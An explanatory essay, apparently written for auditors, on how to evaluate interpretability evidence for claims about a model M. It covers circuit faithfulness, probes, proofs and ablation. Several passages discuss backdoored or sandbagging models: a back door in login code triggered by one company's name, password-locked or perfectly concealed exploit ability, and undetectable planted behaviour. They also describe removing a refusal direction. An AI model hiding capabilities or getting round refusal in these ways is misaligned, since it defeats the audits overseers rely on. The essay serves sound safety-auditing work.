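Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the abilities of leading models.

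An auditor will therefore nearly always have to examine a dense model. One possible solution is to train a sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Gao and colleagues first tested this by changing the value that represents the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translating the change into a dense model. The dense model became much more likely to use the other mark, but the effect was weaker on a second task.

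They suggest that developers could one day train a bridged model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and use it in a safety case. Until someone shows that this works, a circuit found in a sparse model is weak evidence about the dense model that a developer wants to release.

### A small circuit that leaves much of the behaviour behind

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made a small language model easier to interpret by limiting its activity instead of its weights. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can pass on a signal at each token. They trained the model on short children's stories. To find the neurons behind individual predictions, they ranked neurons by how much each affected the prediction, then built up a circuit from them.

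Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98.3%. With 11 neurons working and all the others set to zero, the probability is still about 94%, so the circuit's faithfulness is about 95%. When Korznikov and colleagues set only those 11 neurons to zero, the probability was still about 19%, or roughly 20% of the original. Guessing can't explain this, because "eat" is one of thousands of possible words. By contrast, setting 11 random neurons to zero left 99.8% of the original probability.

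They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. The table gives four of the 16 results, each for the smallest circuit that reached 95% faithfulness.

| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Faithfulness | Share of the behaviour left after ablating the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| better | 10 | 97% | 4% |
| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| treasure | 12 | 95% | 61% |
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 91% |

The model hardly needs the three neurons in the "mirror" circuit, because other neurons support the same prediction. Even circuits of up to 50 neurons never reduced what was left to 20%. A report that gave only size and faithfulness would omit this and make the "mirror" circuit look the best of the four. A developer who deleted the three neurons and claimed that the model could no longer finish the sentence would be wrong.

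The average over all 16 prompts is also misleading because it hides the variation between circuits. With 20 neurons per circuit, faithfulness averages 101% but ranges from 91% to 111%. The circuit with the highest faithfulness predicts "chase" with a probability of about 91%, while the full model gives it 81.5%.

These small counts also leave out the attention heads. Korznikov and colleagues ablated only neurons, so the heads kept moving information between words in every test. The 11 neurons are enough to predict "eat" only together with all the heads. Each circuit also comes from a single prompt, so it can't show how the model completes other sentences about hungry people.

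### What an average over prompts can hide

Suppose M writes login code for 1,000 prompts. It includes a password check in 950 cases and leaves it out in the other 50, all of which mention a particular company. The developer extracts a circuit that always writes the check, and reports that it matches M on 95% of prompts and that nothing in it responds to company names. Both statements are true, but the auditor is looking for the behaviour M shows in the 50 cases where the circuit doesn't match it.

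Cohen's kappa, written κ, is a better measure in this case because it discounts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A circuit that always includes the check would agree with M 95% of the time by chance, so its κ is zero. Suppose another circuit leaves out the check on 50 prompts, as M does, but only 25 of them are the same prompts. It also agrees with M on 950 prompts, but chance agreement is now 90.5%, so its κ is 0.47. Unlike the developer's circuit, this one has captured something about when M leaves out the check.

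An average loss can hide the same problem. A circuit meets the target of 0.15 if it gives the right token a probability of 99% on 95% of prompts and only 6% on the other 5%.

Neither measure helps if the prompts never mention the company. The circuits then appear to match the models perfectly, and the auditor has to find prompts on which they differ. In a replication described below, many circuits did well on the prompts used to find them but failed on a related set that the full model usually got right.

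### When the search invents a mechanism

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work of Gao and colleagues using small models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. Weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but on a third only two of the sparse models did. The circuits also looked easy to understand, but Drori found that they often didn't describe what the models were doing.

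Drori tested whether the search would find a circuit for a meaningless rule. The original task was to continue sentences such as "when Rita went home" with "he" or "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which the model had no reason to have learned. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, while the real task needed about 10 nodes. The difference in size gives some reassurance, but if the search can assemble a circuit for a meaningless rule, it can also assemble one for a sensible rule that the model doesn't follow.

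Other circuits left out steps that the full model takes. One attention head attends mainly to the name in the full model but attends equally to every word in the pruned circuit, where it produces the right answer only because the nodes it reads from respond to little except names. Some nodes also changed roles. One detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model.

Small circuits can do so well partly because of layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size before the next part of the network uses them. After a search has ablated most of the nodes, the remaining signal is weak, and layer normalisation amplifies it, so a few nodes can do what took many in the full model. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

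Drori also found that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, although one might expect larger ones because zero ablation removes constant contributions that the model relies on. Drori used zero ablation for most of the work. With mean ablation, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes, but Drori thinks in hindsight that those larger circuits may have been more faithful.

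Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, so Drori's results do not show that their circuits are wrong. The bracket circuit predicted errors that the full model went on to make, which would be unlikely if the mechanism were invented. But Drori's results show that a circuit can be small, score well and make sense to a reader without matching how the model works.

For a negative claim, the main risk is that an invented circuit looks harmless. Suppose a developer's circuit for M's login code contains only nodes that respond to the programming language and the type of account. If M uses other nodes to write the code, the circuit can't show whether company names affect it.

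### Five choices that changed one comparison

Developers may also make claims about circuit size, for instance that a new version of a model makes decisions more simply. Zhang (2026) tested such a claim on image classifiers in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights of a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, then trained it further to recover some of its accuracy. For 100 of the classes, Zhang then extracted the circuit that decides whether a photograph belongs to the class.

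A circuit can be smaller just because it reproduces its model less well, so Zhang compared circuits at matched fidelity. For each class, Zhang took the κ of the least faithful circuit among the models as the target and trimmed the other circuits to the smallest size that still reached it. For the American alligator, the least faithful circuit had a κ of 0.68 and the original model's circuit had 0.72, so Zhang trimmed the original model's circuit from 16.7% of the model's nodes to 15.8%.

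On this comparison, the circuits took up a slightly larger share of the nodes after pruning, between 15.6% and 15.9% compared with 15.0% in the original model. Counted in weights, they were about three times smaller after 70% pruning and nine times smaller after 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. A developer could therefore report a ninefold reduction or a slight increase from the same circuits.

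Zhang also found that five choices in the extraction method affected the comparison. The table shows them for models with 90% of their weights deleted.

| Choice | Alternative | Zhang's method |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the training images | All images of the class came first. Circuits were 6.1 percentage points larger than the original model's. | Shuffled images. The difference was 1.5 points. |
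| Task for the circuit | Sort images into all 1,000 classes. Pruning raised the share of nodes common to nearly all circuits from 11.9% to 25.0%. | Tell one class from the rest. The share rose from 2.7% to 3.1%. |
| Right answers | The true labels. Circuits could learn rules that the model does not follow. | The model's own decisions, including its mistakes. |
| Layer normalisation | Free to amplify. Circuits looked 2.3 points smaller than the original model's. | Amplification capped. Circuits looked 0.3 points larger. |
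| Measure of fidelity | Raw agreement. Circuits took up 14.2% of the nodes. | κ. Circuits took up 15.9%. |

Neither layer-normalisation difference is statistically clear, and the two tasks in the second row also differed in other settings. The effect of image order is better supported, because a second random order gave nearly the same result as the first. Image order, which few readers would think to ask about, made the difference between the models four times as large.

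The choice of right answers matters most for an auditor who wants to know what a model does. Zhang ran the search on images of an unrelated class, looking for a circuit that would assign them to the target class. The search found circuits that did this correctly for 92.9% of new images, using 19% of the original model's nodes. When the labels were random, so that there was no rule to learn, circuits did little better than chance. The search had evidently built a new rule from parts that the model uses for other purposes, much as Drori's search did.

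Zhang's circuits passed a test that does not depend on the score used to find them. Zhang pruned 70% of the original model's weights without further training, and the model's performance on many classes fell. Restoring the deleted weights inside a class's circuit reversed 93% of the drop, summed over the classes. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. The circuits therefore contain much of what each class depends on, even though their exact size and contents vary with the method.

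### Newer methods and better trade-offs

Several newer methods aim for smaller or more faithful circuits without training a weight-sparse model from scratch. Zhang reports that Yan and colleagues rewrite an existing model's weights as combinations of sparse parts, and find smaller circuits at the same fidelity. If this works on large models, it would avoid the main drawback of Gao and colleagues' approach.

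Others change what counts as a node. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use these features because single neurons can be hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues dispute the need for this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they report that circuits made of neurons can be just as sparse. If they are right, an auditor would have reason to prefer neurons, since a circuit made of features inherits any errors in the autoencoder.

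Those errors can be large. Korznikov and colleagues built a model whose neurons were already easy to interpret, so they could check how well other methods recovered those neurons. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a sparse autoencoder's features scored 0.47 on average. A transcoder, which learns to imitate what a layer does to its input, scored 0.71.

Transcoders can produce a circuit that matches a model's behaviour but gets its mechanism wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a toy model whose mechanism is known in advance. The transcoders could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations that gave the same answers. If a developer claims that M answers without first working out an intermediate fact, such as who the user is, a circuit of this kind could appear to confirm the claim even if it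 is false.

A better curve of faithfulness against size is therefore not enough to show that a method is better. Drori warns against optimising that curve alone, because the search may find explanations that are more convincing but less accurate. A researcher who replied to Drori suggests ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once. If a search always ablates the same nodes, it can choose a set whose effects happen to cancel out. Varying the set makes that harder.

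A node's description may also apply to only some inputs. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes in their quotation-mark circuit had the same meaning across all their training data, but others did not. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes that one component can do different things on different inputs, and so tries to explain individual weights over the whole training distribution.

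### What an auditor should ask for

The developer should provide the whole curve of faithfulness against size. Suppose these are the results for M's login code, with invented numbers:

| Nodes kept | Faithfulness | Prompts out of 1,000 on which the circuit and M differ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 90% | 70 |
| 40 | 96% | 31 |
| 200 | 99% | 9 |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 2 |

A developer who reported only the first row could say that 12 nodes explain 90% of the behaviour. The full table shows that it takes almost 1,500 more nodes to explain nearly all the rest. If seven of the nine prompts in the third row mention the same company, the nodes added after that point may be doing what the developer says M does not do.

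The auditor should therefore see the individual prompts on which the circuit and M differ most, together with κ for the behaviour named in the claim. The developer should also search for new prompts on which they differ, and can use the circuit to decide where to look, as with the bracket circuit and long lists. A circuit that correctly predicts M's mistakes on prompts that weren't used to find it deserves more trust than one with a slightly higher average score.

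The developer should report completeness alongside faithfulness, using the same baseline for both. If M still writes the same code after the developer ablates the circuit, the developer cannot use the circuit to support a claim about everything that affects the code.

The developer should fix the ablation, the penalty λ, the order of the training data and the treatment of layer normalisation before seeing the results, and should state them in the report. Scoring a finished circuit again under a different ablation takes little compute. Suppose its faithfulness is 95% when the other nodes stay at their averages but 40% when they take values from random prompts. The circuit then works only when the rest of the network varies less than it does in deployment.

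Finally, the developer should compare the circuit with random ones that have the same number of nodes in each part of the network. Zhang's circuits agreed with their models on about 90% of images, while random circuits of equal size agreed on at most 68%. Random circuits are a weak baseline, however, because nobody has optimised them. For a harder comparison, the developer should run the same search on a rule that M has no reason to follow, as Drori did. If the search needs 12 nodes for M's login code and 14 for a nonsense rule, the small size of the first circuit is no evidence that M works the way the circuit does.

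## Judging a claim that no mechanism for the behaviour exists

Even a circuit that passes all these checks describes only how M produces one behaviour. Suppose the developer has a convincing 40-node circuit for M's login code, then claims that M has no mechanism for hiding a back door in that code. To show that the 40 nodes were enough, the developer held the rest of M at its average activity and found that M still wrote the login code. But if M has a separate back-door mechanism, much of it may lie in the part held fixed, where this test could not reveal it.

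### One example or every candidate

The claim that no set of components is enough for a behaviour is universal, so one untested set could make it false. The opposite claim, that some set is enough, is existential. One set that works, known as a witness, proves it, however many other sets fail.

The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much evidence each kind of claim needs, then tests the theory by auditing language models. Most of the audits concern attention heads. One prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In a second prompt Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The researchers run the model on both prompts, then copy the outputs of a few chosen heads at the final token from the second run into the first. The swap succeeds if the model now prefers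 "John".

A set of heads counts as sufficient if its swaps succeed on more than a chosen share of prompt pairs, such as 90%. The rest of the model still processes the original prompt, unlike in a test of faithfulness, so a sufficient set carries the choice of name but might not be able to do the task alone.

### How much evidence a claim needs

To establish a claim about a network, an auditor has to rule out rival networks for which the claim is false. Some rivals are easy to rule out because they would give very different results. The information distance, written D*, is the average evidence that one trial gives against the rival that is hardest to tell apart from the actual network, when the auditor uses the best mix of experiments:

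D* = max_w min_Q Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ Qₐ)

Here a is a kind of experiment, such as swapping a particular set of heads, and wₐ is the share of the auditor's trials that use it. Pₐ gives the probabilities of the results on the actual network, and Qₐ gives them on a rival. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(Pₐ/Qₐ) over results from the actual network.

Let α be the highest acceptable chance of certifying a false claim. He and colleagues prove that any procedure that is sure to certify the true claim in the end needs, on average, at least

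log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α at 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so a claim with a D* of 0.01 needs at least 300 trials. They also give a procedure whose cost approaches this minimum as α gets smaller.

Suppose the claim is that some set of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the best set's true rate is p. The nearest rival is a network in which that set succeeds exactly 90% of the time, which gives

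D* = p log(p / 0.9) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / 0.1)

The table shows the minimum cost for three values of p and the median cost in simulated audits of a small network that He and colleagues trained.

| True success rate of the best set | D* | Minimum number of trials | Median in simulated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.010 | 293 | 1,280 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 90.25% | 0.000035 | 85,600 | 328,000 |

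The amount of evidence needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between the best set and the threshold, so cutting the gap to a quarter requires about 16 times as much evidence. A developer who says that a circuit "just" passes 90% therefore needs a great deal of evidence.

If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. Suppose the claim is true of one network and false of another, but every possible result is as likely from one as from the other. Any procedure will then certify the claim equally often for both. Since it may certify the claim at most 5% of the time for the network where it is false, it can certify it at most 5% of the time for the network where it is true.

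He and colleagues built such a pair from networks of four on/off units. In one network, every unit takes input from the other three, so signals feed back. The other is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it, so nothing feeds back. If an auditor sets the input and reads the output two steps later, the two match 57.8% of the time in both networks, whatever state the other units start in. The claim "this network contains no feedback" is true of the chain, but an auditor could not confirm it with any number of these trials.

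Reading the output after either one step or three would distinguish these two networks. But for any delay the auditor fixes, a network with feedback has a larger counterpart without feedback that behaves identically at that delay. Examining the network's internal activity is easier. When the network did have feedback, recording a single interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of feedback in about 17 trials.

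Mahran describes another such case in an argument about uncooperative models. If one possible version of M cannot write exploits and another can but hides the ability perfectly, D* is zero for any experiment that uses only outputs.

### Audits of seven language models

In their main test, He and colleagues audited seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite families. The tasks were choosing the right name, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. Across the 16 combinations of model and task that they audited, the models were at least 98.3% accurate.

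The researchers first searched for small sets of attention heads that might be sufficient for the behaviour. Before running the live trials, they wrote down each claim, the candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 sufficiency claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims, and every certified set passed its threshold again on fresh prompts. The audit neither proved nor disproved the other three claims.

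Researchers usually try many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and report the one with the best score, which partly reflects luck. In tests on six GPT-2 models, when a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method still accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. He et al. avoid this error by counting only evidence collected after the search has proposed a circuit. An auditor can apply the same rule by testing a developer's circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it.

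They also certified all 118 of their universal claims, each a claim that no smaller set of heads reaches a given threshold. Ruling out every head individually in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took roughly 100,000 to 300,000. One model has 336 heads, which form 336 × 335 / 2 = 56,280 pairs, and ruling these out on one task took 112,560 interventions, or two per pair.

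Two failures in a row are enough to dismiss a pair, because a pair that met the threshold of working at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. The 56,280 comparisons don't require a stricter error level. The auditor would wrongly accept the claim that no pair works only if the procedure dismissed the pair that does, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The number of sets still grows very quickly. The last column of this table is for an auditor who wants to show that each set succeeds less than 1% of the time, which takes 299 consecutive failures per set.

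| Heads in the set | Sets among 336 heads | Interventions to exclude a 90% success rate | Interventions to exclude a 1% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 336 | 672 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 56,280 | 112,560 | 17 million |
| 3 | 6.3 million | 12.5 million | 1.9 billion |
| 4 | 522 million | 1 billion | 156 billion |

These are the best cases, in which every swap fails. For sets of ten heads there are about 4 × 10^18 candidates.

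The audits are recent and have limits. He and colleagues ran each live audit once, and they measured error rates by repeating simulated audits on smaller models for which they had calculated the right answers. The swaps also covered only attention heads at the final token, so the audits could not rule out a mechanism in the neurons or one that had finished operating at an earlier token.

### Why excluding small circuits is not enough

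Excluding small circuits does not show that a capability is absent. In all 16 combinations, He and colleagues ruled out every individual head as sufficient at the 90% threshold, yet the models did the tasks almost perfectly. The smallest Qwen model chose the right capital over the alternative on all 2,000 prompts, although no single head or pair of heads was sufficient and a set of three was needed. For the largest model, the smallest sufficient set for choosing names has between two and seven heads, and He and colleagues could not narrow this range further.

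Models that behave in the same way can have circuits of different sizes. At the 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads for the name task, while each of five models with the same design but different random starting weights needs two. All six are at least 98.9% accurate.

A more basic problem is that swapping requires the second prompt in each pair to produce the behaviour, because it tests which heads carry that behaviour across. If no prompt gets M to write a working exploit, the auditor has no successful run to copy from. Swapping any set of heads will then probably fail to produce the exploit, whether M lacks the mechanism or isn't using it. A password-locked model would appear to lack the mechanism if the auditor never typed the password.

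To search for the mechanism properly, the auditor would first have to elicit the behaviour, perhaps by fine-tuning. But if that succeeded within the agreed budget, it would already refute a claim that the capability cannot be elicited. A swap would then help answer the narrower question of whether the fine-tuned model relies on parts that were already in the original weights.

### Several explanations of one network

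A developer might avoid the search by explaining the whole computation. If the explanation accounts for everything M does on a task and includes no step that identifies the user, the developer may conclude that M does not identify the user. That conclusion is justified only if no other explanation fits equally well.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether explanations are unique in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

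For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. In a separate test, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

Suppose a developer explains an XOR network as "A and not B, or B and not A". This explanation never computes "A and B", so the developer claims that the network never does either. Another explanation is "A or B, but not both", which does compute "A and B". If both explanations fit the network, the first does not support the negative claim. The developer would need to show that every explanation that fits leaves out "A and B", which is again a universal claim.

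The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decline was no longer clear beyond four gates.

These totals overstate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many such pairs would give the same answer about whether the network computes "A and B". Their networks are also tiny, and they acknowledge that the problem might differ in large language models. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were still very small.

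They also point out that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. If a developer wants to predict M's mistakes or change its behaviour, any explanation that makes this possible may be enough. A claim that no mechanism exists requires more, because it depends on what the explanation leaves out. Stricter tests can rule out some competing explanations, for instance by requiring a reason for excluding each component. In these experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

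### Assumptions behind a causal claim

Ablation results support a conclusion about a mechanism only under certain assumptions. If the developer ablates a group of heads and M behaves as before, the heads may play no part in the behaviour, other heads may have compensated, or the mechanism may be spread so widely that removing a few heads makes no visible difference. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call the conditions that rule out such alternatives identification assumptions. They argue that anyone making a causal claim about a model's internals should state these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

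To see whether researchers do this, one coder read ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probes and related methods, and answered four questions about each.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | Two make one openly without giving a basis for it. Eight imply one. |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None has a section for them. Six discuss them in part and four do not state them. |
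| Does the paper test whether its claim could be false? | None does so fully. Three do in part and seven do not. |
| Does it treat a score, such as faithfulness, as enough to support the causal claim? | Five do, three do in part and two do not. |

Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, so the counts do not show how common these habits are across the field. They also report that two coders found no section on assumptions in any of 30 papers, but the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether the main text has such a section. The coders agreed only 57% of the time (κ = 0.26) on how far the papers disclosed their assumptions.

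An auditor can ask the developer to complete a sentence such as "If the model had this mechanism, our test would have found it, because ...". For an ablation, the developer would have to argue that the mechanism sits in few enough components for the ablation to disrupt it, that no other components take over, and that the test prompts would have made the model use it. The developer could check whether other components take over by ablating the likely backups at the same time.

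Suppose the developer trains a sparse autoencoder on M, reads through its features and finds none about exploits. The claim that no mechanism exists follows only if the autoencoder captures every feature that matters. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A larger autoencoder might therefore contain the feature that the developer could not find.

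### What a failed probe leaves open

Probes seem better suited to a claim of absence, because they test for information directly and do not require M to show the behaviour. Suppose the developer trains a probe to detect from M's activations whether a piece of code contains a memory flaw, and the probe does no better than chance. The developer may conclude that M does not register such flaws.

The probe could have failed for other reasons. It may have been trained on the wrong layer or token, had too few training examples, or been too simple. Most probes are linear, which means they take a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose M stores the answer in two neurons, each of which is either +1 or −1. Their signs differ if the code has a flaw and match if it is safe. If all four combinations are equally common, each neuron is positive half the time in both cases, so neither neuron alone indicates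 whether the code has a flaw, and no weighted sum of the two can separate flawed code from safe code. M's later layers could still use the answer, because they are not limited to weighted sums.

A probe trained on one model may also fail on another that holds the same information. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by an independent researcher, McCann (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy of a small language model, Pythia-70m, and applied it to copies trained from different random starts. It reconstructed their activations worse than guessing the average would. McCann then used one batch of activations to fit a rotation, which turns all the directions in one model's activations together to line them up with the other's. After the rotation, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on the model it was trained on.

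The largest models in that experiment have only 70 million parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models. It is still a good reason to retrain a probe, or at least realign it, for each separately trained model before treating its failure as evidence that the mechanism is absent.

A probe can also succeed when M has not worked out the answers. A powerful probe with enough training data may memorise them or work them out itself from information about the input text in M's activations. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe scores 90% on the real labels and 88% on random ones, most of its accuracy comes from what the probe itself learned.

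Several controls make a probe's result more informative.

| Control | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Train the same probe to read something that M is known to represent at that place | Whether the method can find information that is there |
| Add an artificial signal to the activations, in weaker and weaker versions | How faint a signal the probe would miss |
| Repeat the search with non-linear probes, at every layer and at several tokens | Whether the failure depends on one choice of probe or place |
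| Train the same probe on random labels | How much it can memorise |
| Train the same probe on a copy of M with untrained weights | How much it can work out from the raw input |

With the artificial signal, the auditor can report how large a signal the probe is able to detect, as well as whether it found one. Suppose the probe detects an artificial signal in one direction when it is 2% as large as the typical activation, but not when it is 1%. If the probe then finds no signal in the model's own activations, that is evidence against a linear signal of 2% or more at that place, but not against a signal stored as in the two-neuron example.

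Even good controls cannot show that M uses the information a probe finds. To test that, the auditor has to change the information and see whether M's behaviour changes. To study refusal this way, He and colleagues took the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Like a linear probe, this gives a direction in the residual stream. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, removing one such direction cut the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction of this kind made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

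This is strong evidence that refusal in these models depends on such a direction, although the scoring had one weakness. A reply counted as a refusal only if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase, so nonsense or a late refusal would have counted as compliance. If removing the direction had changed nothing, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the models might not have used the information or might have held a second copy of it elsewhere.

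### Proofs and their limits

A mathematical proof can cover every input without testing each one, so in principle it could settle a universal claim. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and compares 102 ways of constructing the proof.

For such a small task, checking every input is itself a proof. Four numbers between 0 and 63 form only about 16.8 million inputs, few enough for a computer to check. The result is exact, but the method is infeasible for text. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which requires understanding how the model works, and Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees.

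Much of the loss comes from small effects that the explanation does not account for. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 units, and each of ten components could contribute as much as 1 unit of noise in favour of a wrong answer. In practice the noise mostly cancels out, and the model is nearly always right. But the proof has to allow for all ten components pushing the same way, for a total of 10 units, so it guarantees nothing about the model's accuracy.

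A proof of inability would need to set an upper limit on the success rate, and that limit could also be too loose to be useful. A proof that M writes working exploits on at most 40% of prompts might be correct, but it would not support a claim that the rate is under 1%.

A proof can give a tight bound when it covers only a narrow range of cases. He and colleagues proved that a measure of how strongly the parts of a four-unit network depend on one another stays above 1.004 bits. The lowest value they found by sampling was 1.02, so the bound is close to the true minimum. But the proof applies only when each of the network's 64 probabilities lies between about 0.830 and 0.837. Separately, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied formal verification to circuit discovery. Formal verification proves that a property holds throughout a whole region.

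Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no feasible audit will detect.

Exact negative claims are easiest to prove when they concern what a system can output. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the design of RNA, a molecule that folds back on itself as its bases pair up. In some structures, called pseudoknots, the pairs cross. One standard folding program describes structures with dots and a single kind of bracket, which can represent nested pairs but not crossing ones. It therefore cannot report a pseudoknot for any molecule, and this can be established without running it.

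Chen and colleagues keep this separate from a second negative result. The earlier version of their design system solved none of 60 pseudoknot targets when its designs were evaluated with programs that can represent pseudoknots. This was a failed search on a finite budget, so even if the 60 attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 4.9%.

The exact claim also applies to only one named function, and another function in the same software package can report pseudoknots. A developer could similarly prove that a version of M that can only answer "yes" or "no" cannot print a working exploit in a single answer, whatever its weights contain. That proof would no longer apply if the developer let M write text.

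## Judging a claim that a capability was removed by pruning or unlearning

Developers can also try to make a negative claim true by changing the model. Suppose an early version of M writes a working exploit in 30% of attempts. The developer deletes 3% of the model's neurons, the success rate falls to zero, and the developer announces that it has removed the capability.

### Three conclusions from one deletion

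The fall to zero could support any of three conclusions, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The behaviour depended on the deleted neurons. | The same test on the intact model, on copies missing equally many other neurons, and under more than one kind of ablation |
| The edited model no longer shows the behaviour. | Fresh tasks, strong elicitation and enough attempts on the edited model, plus tests of its other skills |
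| The capability cannot easily return. | Further training of the edited model, compared with a model that never had the skill |

A model whose neurons were deleted to stop it from writing exploits might still write one in, say, 2% of attempts by another route, even if it had depended on those neurons. The deletion might instead have left the model unable to write C at all, in which case it can no longer write the exploits, but the neurons were not specific to them. The model could also fail every test today and recover the ability after an hour of training.

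Developers often fine-tune a pruned model to repair side effects, and the fine-tuning may itself change the behaviour. Zhang separated the two causes in image classifiers by also fine-tuning an unpruned copy. Fine-tuning alone made the circuits larger by 0.24 percentage points of the model's nodes, and pruning added another 0.58. The auditor should ask for a copy of M that was fine-tuned in the same way but not pruned. If that copy's success rate on exploits also falls to zero, the developer can't attribute the drop to the deletion.

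### How other components compensate

Ablating an important component sometimes has surprisingly little effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much it directly adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, and how far that score falls when they ablate the layer. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, since losing a layer can also disrupt later ones, but for most layers it was smaller.

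When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the word's lost score.

Compensation of this size can reverse a ranking of components. Suppose layer A adds 10 points to the right word's score. When a developer ablates it, other layers restore 70% of the loss, so the score falls by 3. Layer B adds 4 points, but no other layer compensates when it is ablated, so the score falls by 4 and B looks more important than A. McGrath and colleagues warn that important components may be the ones most likely to show little effect when ablated.

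Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models partly compensate for the removal of single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. If a head adds 0.5 to a word's score, and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, the remaining 0.3 counts as self-repair. The amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head. An auditor therefore can't correct an ablation result by adding a standard allowance for self-repair.

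*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the components that compensate, again using GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. Three attention heads help write the right name, but ablating all three reduces its lead over the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating those eight heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

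A backup component that does nothing until the main heads are removed can look exactly like one that never does anything. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on each component's separate behaviour in the intact model can always tell the two apart. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and ranks candidates by how much larger the effect is without them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The score dropped to about 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups evidently respond to the loss of the main heads in particular rather than to damage in general.

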